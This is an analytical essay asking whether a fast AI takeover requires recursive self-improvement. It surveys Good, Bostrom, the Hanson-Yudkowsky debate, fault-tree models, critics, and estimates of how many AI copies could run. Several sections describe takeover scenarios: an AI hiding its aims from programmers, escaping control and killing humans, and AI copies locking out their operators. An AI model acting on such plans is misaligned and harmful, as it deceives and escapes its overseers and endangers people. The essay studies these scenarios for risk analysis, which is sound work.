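# Does Fast AI Takeover Require Recursive Self-Improvement?

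## What does self-improvement do in accounts of sudden AI takeover?

An AI takeover is an event or process in which AI systems gain control over the world's future against human wishes, and humans cannot reverse this. It need not involve human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a closely related outcome, permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilization and every realistic means of regaining it. People could survive this and even live comfortably.

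The AI in these accounts is usually misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. Having more computers, more money and fewer interruptions helps with almost any goal, so even a system with no ill will toward anyone might have reason to seek these things and to stop people from taking them away. Sienicki and Sienicki claim only that some systems might behave this way under some constraints, not that every capable AI must.

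In a fast AI takeover, power passes to AI systems in days to months, before institutions can respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a takeover could instead happen slowly and without a coup, as companies and armies hand one decision after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until reversing any of them is no longer practical. Many accounts of fast takeover include a stage of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the work of making better AI systems, which then do that work better still.

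### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for such a stage in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers (2010) quotes this argument in *The Singularity* and fills in the step that makes the process repeat. If people designed the first such machine, and it designs better than people do, then it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

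In Good's original argument, the machine is already far beyond human ability before the intelligence explosion starts, so self-improvement extends superhuman ability rather than creating it. Chalmers starts lower, with a machine somewhat more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and argues from there to one that exceeds us as we exceed mice. Accounts of takeover often start lower still, at about human level, so self-improvement has to add more ability.

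Even if each machine designs a better successor, the total improvement may be small. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, that successor manages a 5% gain, the next 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, none will be more than about 21% more capable than the first machine. An explosion requires gains that stay the same size or grow with each generation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson later argued at length over whether gains would do so.

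Chalmers also separates an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster but no better. The two are logically independent. In one of his examples, each machine takes two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first generation takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total approaches four years however many generations there are. After ten generations the machines run 1,024 times as fast as the original and are about 2.6 times as intelligent, on whatever scale is used. The same ten generations would take twenty years if the machines got no faster. If they got faster but no more intelligent, the last would still think 1,024 times as fast as the original. Chalmers grants that physical limits would eventually end the series, but the example shows that speed and ability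 can have separate sources.

### Bostrom's four phases

Good's conclusion is about machines and does not address who governs the world afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the two subjects in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which outlines a takeover in four phases.

In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a seed AI, an early AI designed to rewrite and improve its own program. At first it depends on its programmers for nearly everything. As it becomes more capable, it does more of the work itself.

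The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI becomes the main source of its own progress. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's discussion of speed, uses "crossover" for the point at which much of the effort to improve the AI comes from the AI itself. After that point, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. An intelligence explosion follows and turns the system into a superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

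In the next phase, covert preparation, the AI works out a long-term plan and conceals its aims, because programmers who understood them might shut it down. It behaves cooperatively, and escapes human control if the plan requires it. In the last phase, overt implementation, the AI is strong enough that it no longer needs to hide. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing humans at the start to remove opposition.

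Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help in such a campaign: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, explains that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. An AI would not need to start with all six, because a system that is good enough at AI research could build the other skills for itself through recursive self-improvement.

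Self-improvement supplies three things that the later phases of a takeover rely on. The first is ability beyond the human level, which the AI would otherwise lack when it tries to deceive its programmers and defeat governments. The second is speed. If the intelligence explosion is over in weeks, the institutions facing the AI will have prepared for a much weaker system or not at all. The third is a lead over everyone else, since abilities that rival projects share would not give the AI an advantage over them. On Bostrom's account, an accelerating loop that starts slightly earlier in one project could leave the runner-up far behind when it matters.

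The lead matters because it could give its holder what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". An AI or a human group could hold such an advantage, which would make takeover possible, but the holder might decline to use it.

Self-improvement is one possible source of ability, speed and a lead, but each of these might come from something else. A long training run might produce a system that is superhuman when its developers first switch it on. A hardware overhang, meaning computing power that already exists when a new AI arrives, might let the AI immediately run at high speed or as an enormous number of copies. Secrecy or a rival's mistake might provide the lead. Whether fast takeover requires self-improvement depends on how good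 these substitutes are and whether an AI would need all three advantages.

### Takeoff and takeover

A fast takeoff is a rise in AI capability from about human level to far beyond it in days to months, while a takeover is a change in who holds power. Either can happen without the other, but writers often conflate them because in Bostrom's scenario a fast takeoff leads directly to a takeover.

*Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow takeoff in which, for fifty years after AIs reach average human intelligence, some people are still smarter than the AIs. People use the time to test the systems and to build institutions for living with them. Suppose that over those fifty years AI systems come to operate the power grids, the payment networks and most military drones, and that nearly all of them are copies of a few models. Their ability doesn't jump in any single year. Then one weekend the copies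 lock out their human operators together, and by Monday nobody can dislodge them. The takeover takes two days even though capability grew over half a century. The systems' conduct changed suddenly, and the change was effective because of the access people had granted them over the years.

This example shows only that such a sequence is coherent. Fifty years of testing might well expose systems inclined to behave this way, which is the hope behind the *FAQ*'s picture of a slow takeoff. Still, the access assumed in the example is not far-fetched. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the cost of switching AI off to rise as economies come to depend on it.

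A fast takeoff could also leave the distribution of power roughly unchanged. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humanity to a human facing a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant facing a mouse. Grace suggests that an AI's many copies might together outperform the rest of humanity and still hold no strategic advantage, because different owners would direct them toward different ends.

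*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by the AI company Anthropic, argues that even fully automated AI development would not by itself bring immediate change to industry or government. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or move up an election whose date is set by a constitution. These delays are good reasons to expect the benefits of AI to arrive unevenly, but they offer less protection against a misaligned system, because it would have no reason to follow legal timetables.

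### Three meanings of self-improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that researchers use "self-improvement" for everything from a chatbot revising a draft to systems that conduct AI research on their own. The meanings that matter for takeover are self-rewriting, automated AI research and reinvestment.

A seed AI is a single program that edits itself, keeps the edits, and uses the revised version to make the next round of changes. This is close to the definition of self-improvement in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026). Modest versions exist. *ReSI* (2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, which modifies its own code and checks each change against coding tests. These tests act as a fixed outside standard. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded improvement, which is measured against such a standard, from an open-ended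 process in which the system also rewrites the criteria for what counts as better. They report that nearly all the published work is bounded.

In automated AI research, AI systems do most of the work of designing and training the next generation of AI systems, which then takes over that work. No program has to modify its own code. Hendrycks and colleagues call the fully autonomous version an "intelligence recursion" and illustrate it with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which together match the raw working time of a million human researchers. If all this labor sped up progress only tenfold, they write, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Assuming such a small speedup from so much labor allows for large bottlenecks, such as experiments that take time to run.

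*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the "self" in "self-improvement" in a purely structural sense, meaning that the process feeds back into itself, whether or not any individual system does. Eric Drexler took a similar view in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He held that automating research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that self-transforming agents have no natural role in it.

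Reinvestment is any loop in which the output of AI pays for more AI. A company can sell access to a model, buy chips with the revenue and train a larger model, even if human engineers do all of the research. Anthropic's 2026 video for prospective investors, transcribed by Willison (2026), helps distinguish this loop from automated research. The company calculates its effective computing power as physical capacity multiplied by "compute multipliers", which are discoveries that get more out of the same hardware. With a fourfold multiplier, 100 units of hardware can do the training that once took 400. Reinvested revenue adds physical capacity, while research raises the multiplier, and Anthropic expects its Claude models eventually to find multipliers without human help. The two loops can run at the same time, though probably at different speeds, because a discovery can be applied to existing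 machines while a data center takes time to build.

From here on, recursive self-improvement means automated AI research unless another sense is named.

Even that sense is imprecise, because "most of the work" depends on what one counts. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Yet the company says that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, because it reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. In September 2026, OpenAI said that agents handled much of the daily labor in its laboratory, but that people still set the research priorities. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). AI therefore does most of the work at Anthropic if one counts lines of code, but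 at neither company if one counts decisions about what to try next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that month of a strong expectation that the pace of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement.

The choice of meaning for "recursive self-improvement" can settle the title question before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose human researchers train a roughly human-level AI, the company runs 100,000 copies, and within a month the copies seize power without having designed a successor. This takeover involves no self-rewriting or automated research, but it probably involves reinvestment, because sales of earlier models helped pay for the hardware. Suppose instead that the copies first spend six months developing a more capable successor, which then seizes power. This takeover involves automated research but still no self-rewriting.

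If self-improvement means an AI rewriting itself, either story supports the answer that fast takeover doesn't require it. If it means reinvestment, almost any realistic scenario will include it, but only as a background condition that doesn't explain why the takeover was sudden. If it means automated research, the answer is open to dispute. It depends on whether the month-long takeover by human-level copies could succeed, or whether some other route could work without a new generation of AI.

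### Necessary, sufficient, or just more likely

The strict claim that recursive self-improvement is necessary means that no fast takeover can happen without it, so one workable route around it would refute the claim. Bostrom's four phases describe one way a takeover might go, so they do not imply this claim. In a looser, practical sense, recursive self-improvement is necessary if other routes are possible but too improbable to plan for. Refuting the strict claim does not refute the practical one, which may be all that people mean when they say that takeover "requires" an intelligence explosion.

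A stage is sufficient if a fast takeover follows whenever it occurs. The claim that self-improvement is sufficient is much harder to defend, because the loop might level off, as in the series that stalled at 21%. It might also produce systems that do what their developers want, or run in several competing projects at once so that none gets far ahead.

Recursive self-improvement could fail both tests and still account for most of the danger. In an example with invented numbers, it has a 50% chance of occurring, and a fast takeover has a 20% chance if it occurs and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability of a fast takeover is then 11%, and ten of those eleven points come from worlds with recursive self-improvement. Governments that watched only for recursive self-improvement would be watching for the right thing in ten out of eleven fast takeovers. But that result depends heavily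 on the 2% figure. If spare hardware, mass copying or a system superhuman from its first run raised it to 10%, a third of all fast takeovers would happen without recursive self-improvement.

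## Why did self-improvement come to be seen as the indispensable stage?

One argument that a fast takeover is very unlikely without self-improvement starts from how weak a new human-level AI would be. It could do what a skilled person can do remotely, but it would face eight billion people with governments and armies, and its developers' rivals would probably have systems nearly as good. To win within months, it would have to become far more capable than its opponents before they responded. Human researchers usually need years for advances that large, and other laboratories copy their results along the way. An AI that did the research itself could work at machine speed inside one project, unseen by outsiders. On this view, only self-improvement could make an AI far more capable, do so quickly, and put it ahead of its rivals. Spare hardware, for example, would let a human-level AI run faster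 or in more copies, but it would not make any copy cleverer, and rivals could use spare hardware too.

This case relies on the claims that self-improvement would run away once it started and that the resulting gains would stay within one project. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended both claims in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for one AI becoming far more capable than anything else in existence over weeks or hours.

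### Yudkowsky's feedback loop

Yudkowsky began with the processes that have produced improvements in the past. Natural selection produced better brains over hundreds of millions of years while working in much the same way. Human brains then produced science and technology, though the brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years. In each case, a nearly constant process yielded progress at a steady or rising rate. A product rarely changed the process that made it, but sexual reproduction, which evolved, altered how evolution worked.

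An AI that could do AI research would continually change how it solves problems. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI uses such an algorithm itself, so it can install the improved version and approach the next problem with a better memory.

One of the posts, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compares this to investing. A $10,000 bond pays $500 a year. An owner who spends every payment receives $25,000 over fifty years and still has the original $10,000. An owner who reinvests every payment at the same 5% ends up with about $115,000. In the first case, the return after *t* years is *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment. In the second, the rate of growth depends on what has already accumulated, so that d*y*/d*t* = *my*, where *m* is now the interest rate,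 and growth is exponential. Yudkowsky thought human technology had grown in roughly this way while brains stayed constant. An AI that also improved its own thinking would resemble an investor whose interest rate rose with her wealth. He offered such equations only to explain why past trends might not continue, and did not believe anyone could solve them to predict a real AI's course.

Feedback can also stop after a few improvements. An optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster, might become 50% faster when applied to its own code and then never improve again. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could modify its own rules for finding better rules. It made some useful changes and then stopped making progress.

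Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 new ones, less than 1% of the original number remain after 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.0006, the number grows about 400-fold. He concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall or explode, because a gentle rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. But the multiplication factor can change. An AI might start with a factor above 1, then fall below 1 as it uses up the easier improvements. Its gains before then could be anywhere from slight to enormous.

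Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that returns would be high enough. If better brains had become steeply harder to find, the last steps toward human intelligence should have taken much longer than the earlier ones, and they did not. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size. This is decent evidence against a barrier just below the human level, but it provides little evidence about designs above that level. Yudkowsky acknowledged that deliberate design might run into diminishing returns where evolution had not, though he thought this unlikely.

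Yudkowsky's argument that one project would pull away depends on speed. People cannot rewrite their brains, so the self-improvement loop would start in whichever machine first became capable of it. Suppose the intelligence explosion takes three weeks and the nearest rival is three months behind. The leader's AI will have finished about ten weeks before the rival's begins. In Yudkowsky's account, that AI could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades, so ten weeks might be enough to make the rival irrelevant.

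### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that tools can help to improve one another, but he doubted that a single team could get far by keeping the process to itself. He described an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools and sells almost nothing until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

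The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that showing the team modern software would have made much difference. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

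If AI improves in this way, each project gets most of its advances from outside, and its rivals get them too. According to Hanson, the best competitor's lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices or when early wins make later ones easier, and shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, or when they buy what they need from one another. The first farmers and industrialists gained less over their competitors than early life forms had over theirs, which Hanson attributed mainly to leakier information. In a 1999 essay, *Dreams of Autarky*, he had argued that innovation in each part of the world depends on innovation everywhere else, whereas in visions of a local singularity, a small group manages without the rest.

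Hanson found the proposed speed hardest to believe. He gave a one-hour doubling time as an example of what Yudkowsky's view seemed to require. At that rate an AI would become about a thousand times as capable in ten hours, far faster than any earlier trend would suggest. Only such speed makes a small head start decisive. If the same improvement took five years, other teams could catch up or copy it, and governments could react.

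Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop had been weak because the team's tools got better but the brains using them did not. He also expected fewer ideas to leak from AI projects. Engelbart had little reason to hide the mouse from fellow scientists, while AI projects with conflicting values would have less reason to cooperate.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what AI lacked. Hanson found it plausible that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, so he defended Cyc, Lenat's later project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. If he was right, a clever redesign could not produce a sudden jump, and a new project would want to import the knowledge others had collected. Yudkowsky thought Cyc held words with almost no understanding behind them, and that adding more would not help. Modern language models lend some support to both views. They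 absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge, but they learn it through general-purpose training on text instead of having it entered by hand.

Hanson remained critical in a later passage, quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, where he compared the local intelligence explosion to a comic-book plot about a super-villain in a secret laboratory. He argued that over sixty years of research, the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he could change his view of intelligence if he saw examples of "big, lumpy innovations" that greatly improved a system.

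Hanson and Yudkowsky spent so much of the debate on whether self-improvement would be fast and local that readers could easily conclude that takeover depended on it. Both men's arguments were broader. Yudkowsky listed hardware overhang, in the form of fast processors and poorly defended computers on the internet, as a separate contributor to a sudden rise. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another of his 2008 posts, described human brains as effectively discontinuous with chimpanzee brains. That difference arose without any ape redesigning its own brain. Hanson argued that if innovations spread quickly, no project will get far ahead by any method, including self-improvement.

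### Self-improvement in a fault tree

By 2016, self-improvement had a fixed place in a formal model. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear plant might fail. The disaster goes at the top, and the events that could cause it go underneath. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one is enough.

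Their disaster is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, and six conditions must all hold for it to occur:

- It is possible for an AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself.
- Someone creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Without a seed AI, the catastrophe cannot happen in this model, however badly everything else goes.

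Lower in the tree, the containment branch has three routes to a hard takeoff, meaning one too fast for people to intervene. The AI might find abundant hardware to run on, rapidly develop faster hardware, or rapidly write smarter software. Barrett and Baum call only the software route an intelligence explosion. The first route doesn't require the AI to invent anything, because the hardware already exists. But all three routes start from a seed AI, so even a takeoff driven entirely by spare computers appears in the model as a form of self-improvement.

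The tree requires a seed AI because Barrett and Baum chose to model only scenarios that begin with one. They note that other scenarios might also do great harm. They took the tree's structure from published work, much of it Bostrom's, so it is good evidence of what writers on the subject had in mind, but not evidence that other routes are closed. An analyst who thought that ordinary copies of a human-level AI could seize power would add a second branch under an OR gate at the top. The catastrophe could then happen without a seed AI, which would be necessary only for the first branch.

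Barrett and Baum also define a seed AI broadly. The improvements may be to hardware or software, and any AI with roughly human-level general intelligence counts, since it could program better AIs. A human-level AI would therefore meet the seed-AI condition even if it seized power without designing anything. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" even more broadly, to include cases in which humans still do almost all of the work. Yudkowsky had resisted this kind of widening in 2008, when people told him that humanity was already improving itself. He replied that inventing farming and rewriting one's own source code were different things, and that people needed to distinguish them before they could argue about whether they would have similar effects.

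### What the argument was for

Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, has argued that critics misunderstood why self-improvement received so much attention. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), he and Rob Bensinger recall that around 2008 most people either ignored advanced AI or expected it to have modest effects. Some thought AI could not exceed humans by much. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected computing to keep improving at its usual pace even after AIs joined the research. Self-improvement was a reply to all of them, because even a modest first human-level AI could work on its own design, and so AI would eventually leave humans far behind.

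This argument shows how far AI could go, but not how it would first become dangerous. Soares thinks an AI might do enormous damage before it improves itself much. If its mind is complicated and messy enough, it might master nanotechnology and use it to kill everyone before it understands its own workings well enough to redesign them. He describes this as the big update of the preceding decade. Deep learning, which trains large networks without requiring anyone to understand what they learn, had shown that people might stumble into a very powerful AI. He still sees a decent chance that self-improvement would play an important role early on.

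A review posted under the essay disputes this history. According to the reviewer, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where Yudkowsky worked, planned to build a seed AI. The reviewer cites the institute's website from about 2006 and a 2011 debate in which Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The reviewer thinks the institute discussed self-improvement so much partly because it intended to build an AI that would improve itself.

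The reviewer has the stronger historical argument, and Soares and Bensinger concede part of it when they say that a seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning took off. People who intend to build a seed AI will naturally describe a future in which somebody builds one, which helps explain how one route came to be treated as the whole danger. But this history doesn't make the route necessary, so it doesn't affect Soares's account on that point.

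### From doubting an explosion to doubting a takeover

If takeover depends on an intelligence explosion, then a good argument against the explosion is also a good argument against takeover. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reasons in this way. He starts from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, *O*, divided by "recalcitrance", *R*, which is how strongly the system resists improvement:

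d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Suppose effort rises in proportion to intelligence because the AI is doing the work. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linear if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, because the two cancel. An AI that starts at 1 unit and initially improves at a rate of 1 unit per year would reach about 148 units after five years in the exponential case and 6 in the linear one. Benthall writes that in the linear case there would be no explosion "and therefore much less catastrophic AI risk".

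He expects recalcitrance to be high because intelligence depends on prediction. He considers an ideal reasoner that starts with some beliefs and revises them by the rules of probability as data arrive. It could improve by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better beliefs, or getting better data. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate or run faster than the hardware allows. The reasoner has no intelligent way to choose better starting beliefs before it has evidence, and evidence has to come from the outside world. Rewriting its own code can therefore improve it only up to a limit, after which it needs more hardware and more data.

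We can know that a ceiling exists without knowing how far below it present systems are. A perfectly accurate reasoner running at the limit of a large data center might be far more capable than any human. And if AIs become more capable through hardware and data, idle data centers and very large training runs deserve more attention. Benthall suggests that regulators of computing hardware and data storage may matter more than the people who design algorithms. He grants that his argument against an explosion isn't decisive, but still advises people worried about AI to focus elsewhere.

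The inference from doubts about self-improvement to a low risk of fast takeover needs three premises:

1. A fast takeover requires an AI with great ability, gained quickly, and a lead over its rivals.
2. Only an intelligence explosion could supply all three.
3. An intelligence explosion is unlikely.

Benthall argues for the third premise and takes something like the second from Bostrom's scenario. Without the second, the third shows only that one route to takeover is unlikely. The second could be false, because several other sources might together supply ability, speed and a lead. The first could also be false, if AI systems could win without all three.

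The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful version of the argument. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, targets the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He gives five reasons for doubt:

- Such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
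- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of a calculation becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole runs only ten times as fast.
- Chips use energy and are made of atoms, so physical limits eventually intervene.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings and weather prediction.

These objections are serious for growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but weaker against a shorter burst. Thorstad acknowledges that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. In semiconductors, one of his own examples, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, yet the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022 because companies kept adding researchers and money. AI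 systems that do research could be another way of adding researchers. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a later reply to the hypothesis's philosophical critics, defends a weaker version than Thorstad's, in which there is a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research.

Thorstad commends efforts to argue for catastrophic risk without relying on an intelligence explosion, but he thinks these arguments face three hurdles. If powerful AI arrives slowly, competitors and governments have time to react, so it is harder to see how one system would come to dominate. If the AI lacks extraordinary powers, proponents have to explain how hacking, money and persuasion would be enough to defeat humanity. And if the danger is distant, people might do better to leave it to a later generation that knows more.

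The first two hurdles support the second premise but do not establish it. They are reasons to think that an AI would lack a lead or sufficient ability without an explosion. But an AI that was already superhuman when its developers first ran it would arrive quickly and have extraordinary powers, even if it never improved itself. Thorstad mentions such leaps in a footnote and replies that nobody has yet shown that they are likely. Whether human-level systems could win by numbers alone is also a separate question from how fast intelligence can grow. Thorstad's third hurdle is about when to act and has no bearing on whether a takeover would be fast.

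How much the critics' arguments should reassure anyone therefore depends on how likely a fast takeover is without an explosion. In the earlier invented example, the chance of a fast takeover was 20% with an explosion and 2% without one. If the critics persuade someone to lower the probability of an explosion from 50% to 5%, the overall chance of a fast takeover falls from 11% to about 3%. But if the chance without an explosion is 10% instead of 2%, the same change lowers the overall chance only from 15% to 10.5%, and even proof that an explosion was impossible would leave it at 10%.

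## How many copies of a new AI could run at once?

The chance of a fast takeover without an intelligence explosion depends partly on what a new human-level AI could do with existing computers. The simplest possibility is mass copying, which means running very many copies of the AI at once. A trained model is a file of numbers, so copying it costs almost nothing. But each copy needs computing power to run, which limits how many can run at once.

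Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) considers what would happen if chips kept getting cheaper while nobody knew how to write the software for a human-level AI. When someone finally works it out, the world may have far more computing power than one copy needs, so a great many copies could start at once. If hardware is the bottleneck instead, the first AI will arrive when the biggest available computer can only just run it, and copies will be scarce for a while. Kaj Sotala's 2012 survey of the advantages digital minds would have over people also lists the ability to copy themselves onto available hardware.

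In this early version of the idea, a hardware overhang builds up because people lack a program worth running. Modern AI adds another source of overhang. Training a model takes so much computing power that developers already have the machines to run many copies of it when training ends, even if no chip had ever sat idle.

### Why training takes more computation than running

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses. Training on one token takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to change each parameter. Training therefore takes only about three times as much computation per token as running the model. Training and running differ much more in how many tokens they involve.

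If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, the same amount of computation could later generate 30 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 30 trillion tokens amount to 125 million days of thinking, or a year's work for about 500,000 people. The model's size doesn't affect this result, because doubling the number of parameters doubles the computation per token for both training and running the model.

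*Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of similar size, that OpenAI could have run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words a second. GPT-4 was well below human level at most jobs, so these copies were not equivalent to 300,000 human workers. But the same calculation applies to a more capable model.

### The copy formula

Suppose a developer spends as much computation on running copies as it spent on training. The total computation used by the copies is their number, multiplied by what each uses per second, multiplied by the number of seconds they run. Setting this equal to the training computation and rearranging gives:

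copies = training computation ÷ (computation per copy per second × seconds run)

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies a developer could run in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He took his figures from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation a transformative AI would need. He assumed that a human-level AI would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compared this number to 5–10% of the world's working-age people.

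This was a projection for an AI arriving around 2036, and both inputs were very uncertain. Karnofsky assumed that running the AI would take a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training was ten times her central estimate of the computation available for training in 2036. For simplicity, he also assumed that human-level AI would arrive as one system from one training run, which Cotra's report did not predict.

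If each copy needs 100 times as much computation, or 10^16 operations per second, the same training budget supports about 3.2 million copies for a year. This is 1% of the original number, but still more than the number of people in the United States armed forces, including reserves. Even if the original estimate of computation per copy is 100 times too low, a developer could therefore run a very large workforce, but it would not rival humanity in numbers.

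Running the copies for a year is an arbitrary choice. To find how many copies could start on the day training ends, the calculation should use the length of the training run in seconds. If training took 100 days, the machines that did it can perform 10^30 operations every 100 days, enough to run about 1.2 billion of Karnofsky's copies at once. If training took two years, they can run only about 160 million.

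A copy that thinks ten times as fast uses about ten times as much computation per second, so the same machines can run only a tenth as many. Chips also tend to do less useful arithmetic per second when generating text than when training a model. Epoch AI assumed that running models uses only 5–30% of a chip's capacity. If training used 40% of capacity and running the model used 10%, the formula would give four times too many copies.

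### Current estimates

Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run each AI worker still looks reasonable, but his figure for training was far beyond what any company had in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 used 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. At the pace of human thought, this comes to about 1 trillion to 5 trillion operations per second, far below Karnofsky's 100 trillion. But GPT-5 often used many more tokens than a person would to do the same job, which could bring the computing power per worker up to his figure or somewhat above it. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI could use about 10^25 operations a day to run models. At that rate, Karnofsky's 10^30 training operations would take about 270 years.

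Epoch AI used these figures to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks that its models could already do. It counted the chips that OpenAI used to run models, about 44% of its total, but not those used for training and experiments. It estimated that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on the capacity of the counted chips and, separately, on the number of messages that ChatGPT sends.

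Converting tokens into workers was harder. If a GPT-5 token is equivalent to a token of human thought, 19 trillion tokens a day equal the work of about 80 million people. Epoch AI also looked at software tasks that take a person an hour, on which GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. By that standard, the same output equals the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get a central estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A third method, which divides the available computation by a rough estimate of what a human brain uses, gives only about 100,000.

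These estimates differ by a factor of 700, mostly because they define a worker differently. Estimates of how many chips OpenAI has differ by less than that.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's stock of chips also grew quickly, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. One million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. A company with this many chips can run many copies of a model while a training run is still underway, and the formula, which counts only one run's computation, may understate how many copies it could support.

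Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a higher figure in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Part of his definition of the "powerful AI" he expects soon is that the resources used to train it could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10–100 times human speed. He says this matches the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. One million instances at those speeds would do as much thinking as 10 million to 100 million people, and he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses. He does not show the calculation, and he notes that the copies might often have to wait for slower software or for the physical world.

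AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* arrives at a similar total, projecting that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed with 6% of its computing resources. But the forecast assumes that the company first makes large gains in algorithmic efficiency, in a scenario where AI systems do much of the research, so it cannot be used to estimate what copying would achieve without self-improvement.

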